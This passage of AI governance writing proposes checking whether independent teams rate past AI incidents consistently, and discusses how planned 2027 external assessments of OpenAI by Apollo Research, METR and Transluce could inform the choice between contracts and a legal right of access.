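People who want to wait for better measures could test how far away these are by having several teams independently rate the same 20 old incidents by seriousness, without knowing how they ended. If the teams mostly agreed, and the incidents they rated worst had gone on to cause harm, regulators would already have a rough scale. If the ratings were close to random, an official grade for each developer would be premature, though outsiders could still investigate.

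The pilots at OpenAI will provide some evidence in 2027 on whether Apollo Research, METR and Transluce find serious problems that OpenAI's staff missed, and whether OpenAI changes anything as a result. Useful findings under the present restrictions would strengthen the case for relying on contracts a while longer. If the assessors instead report that they couldn't follow up their most worrying leads, the case for a legal right of access would be much stronger.
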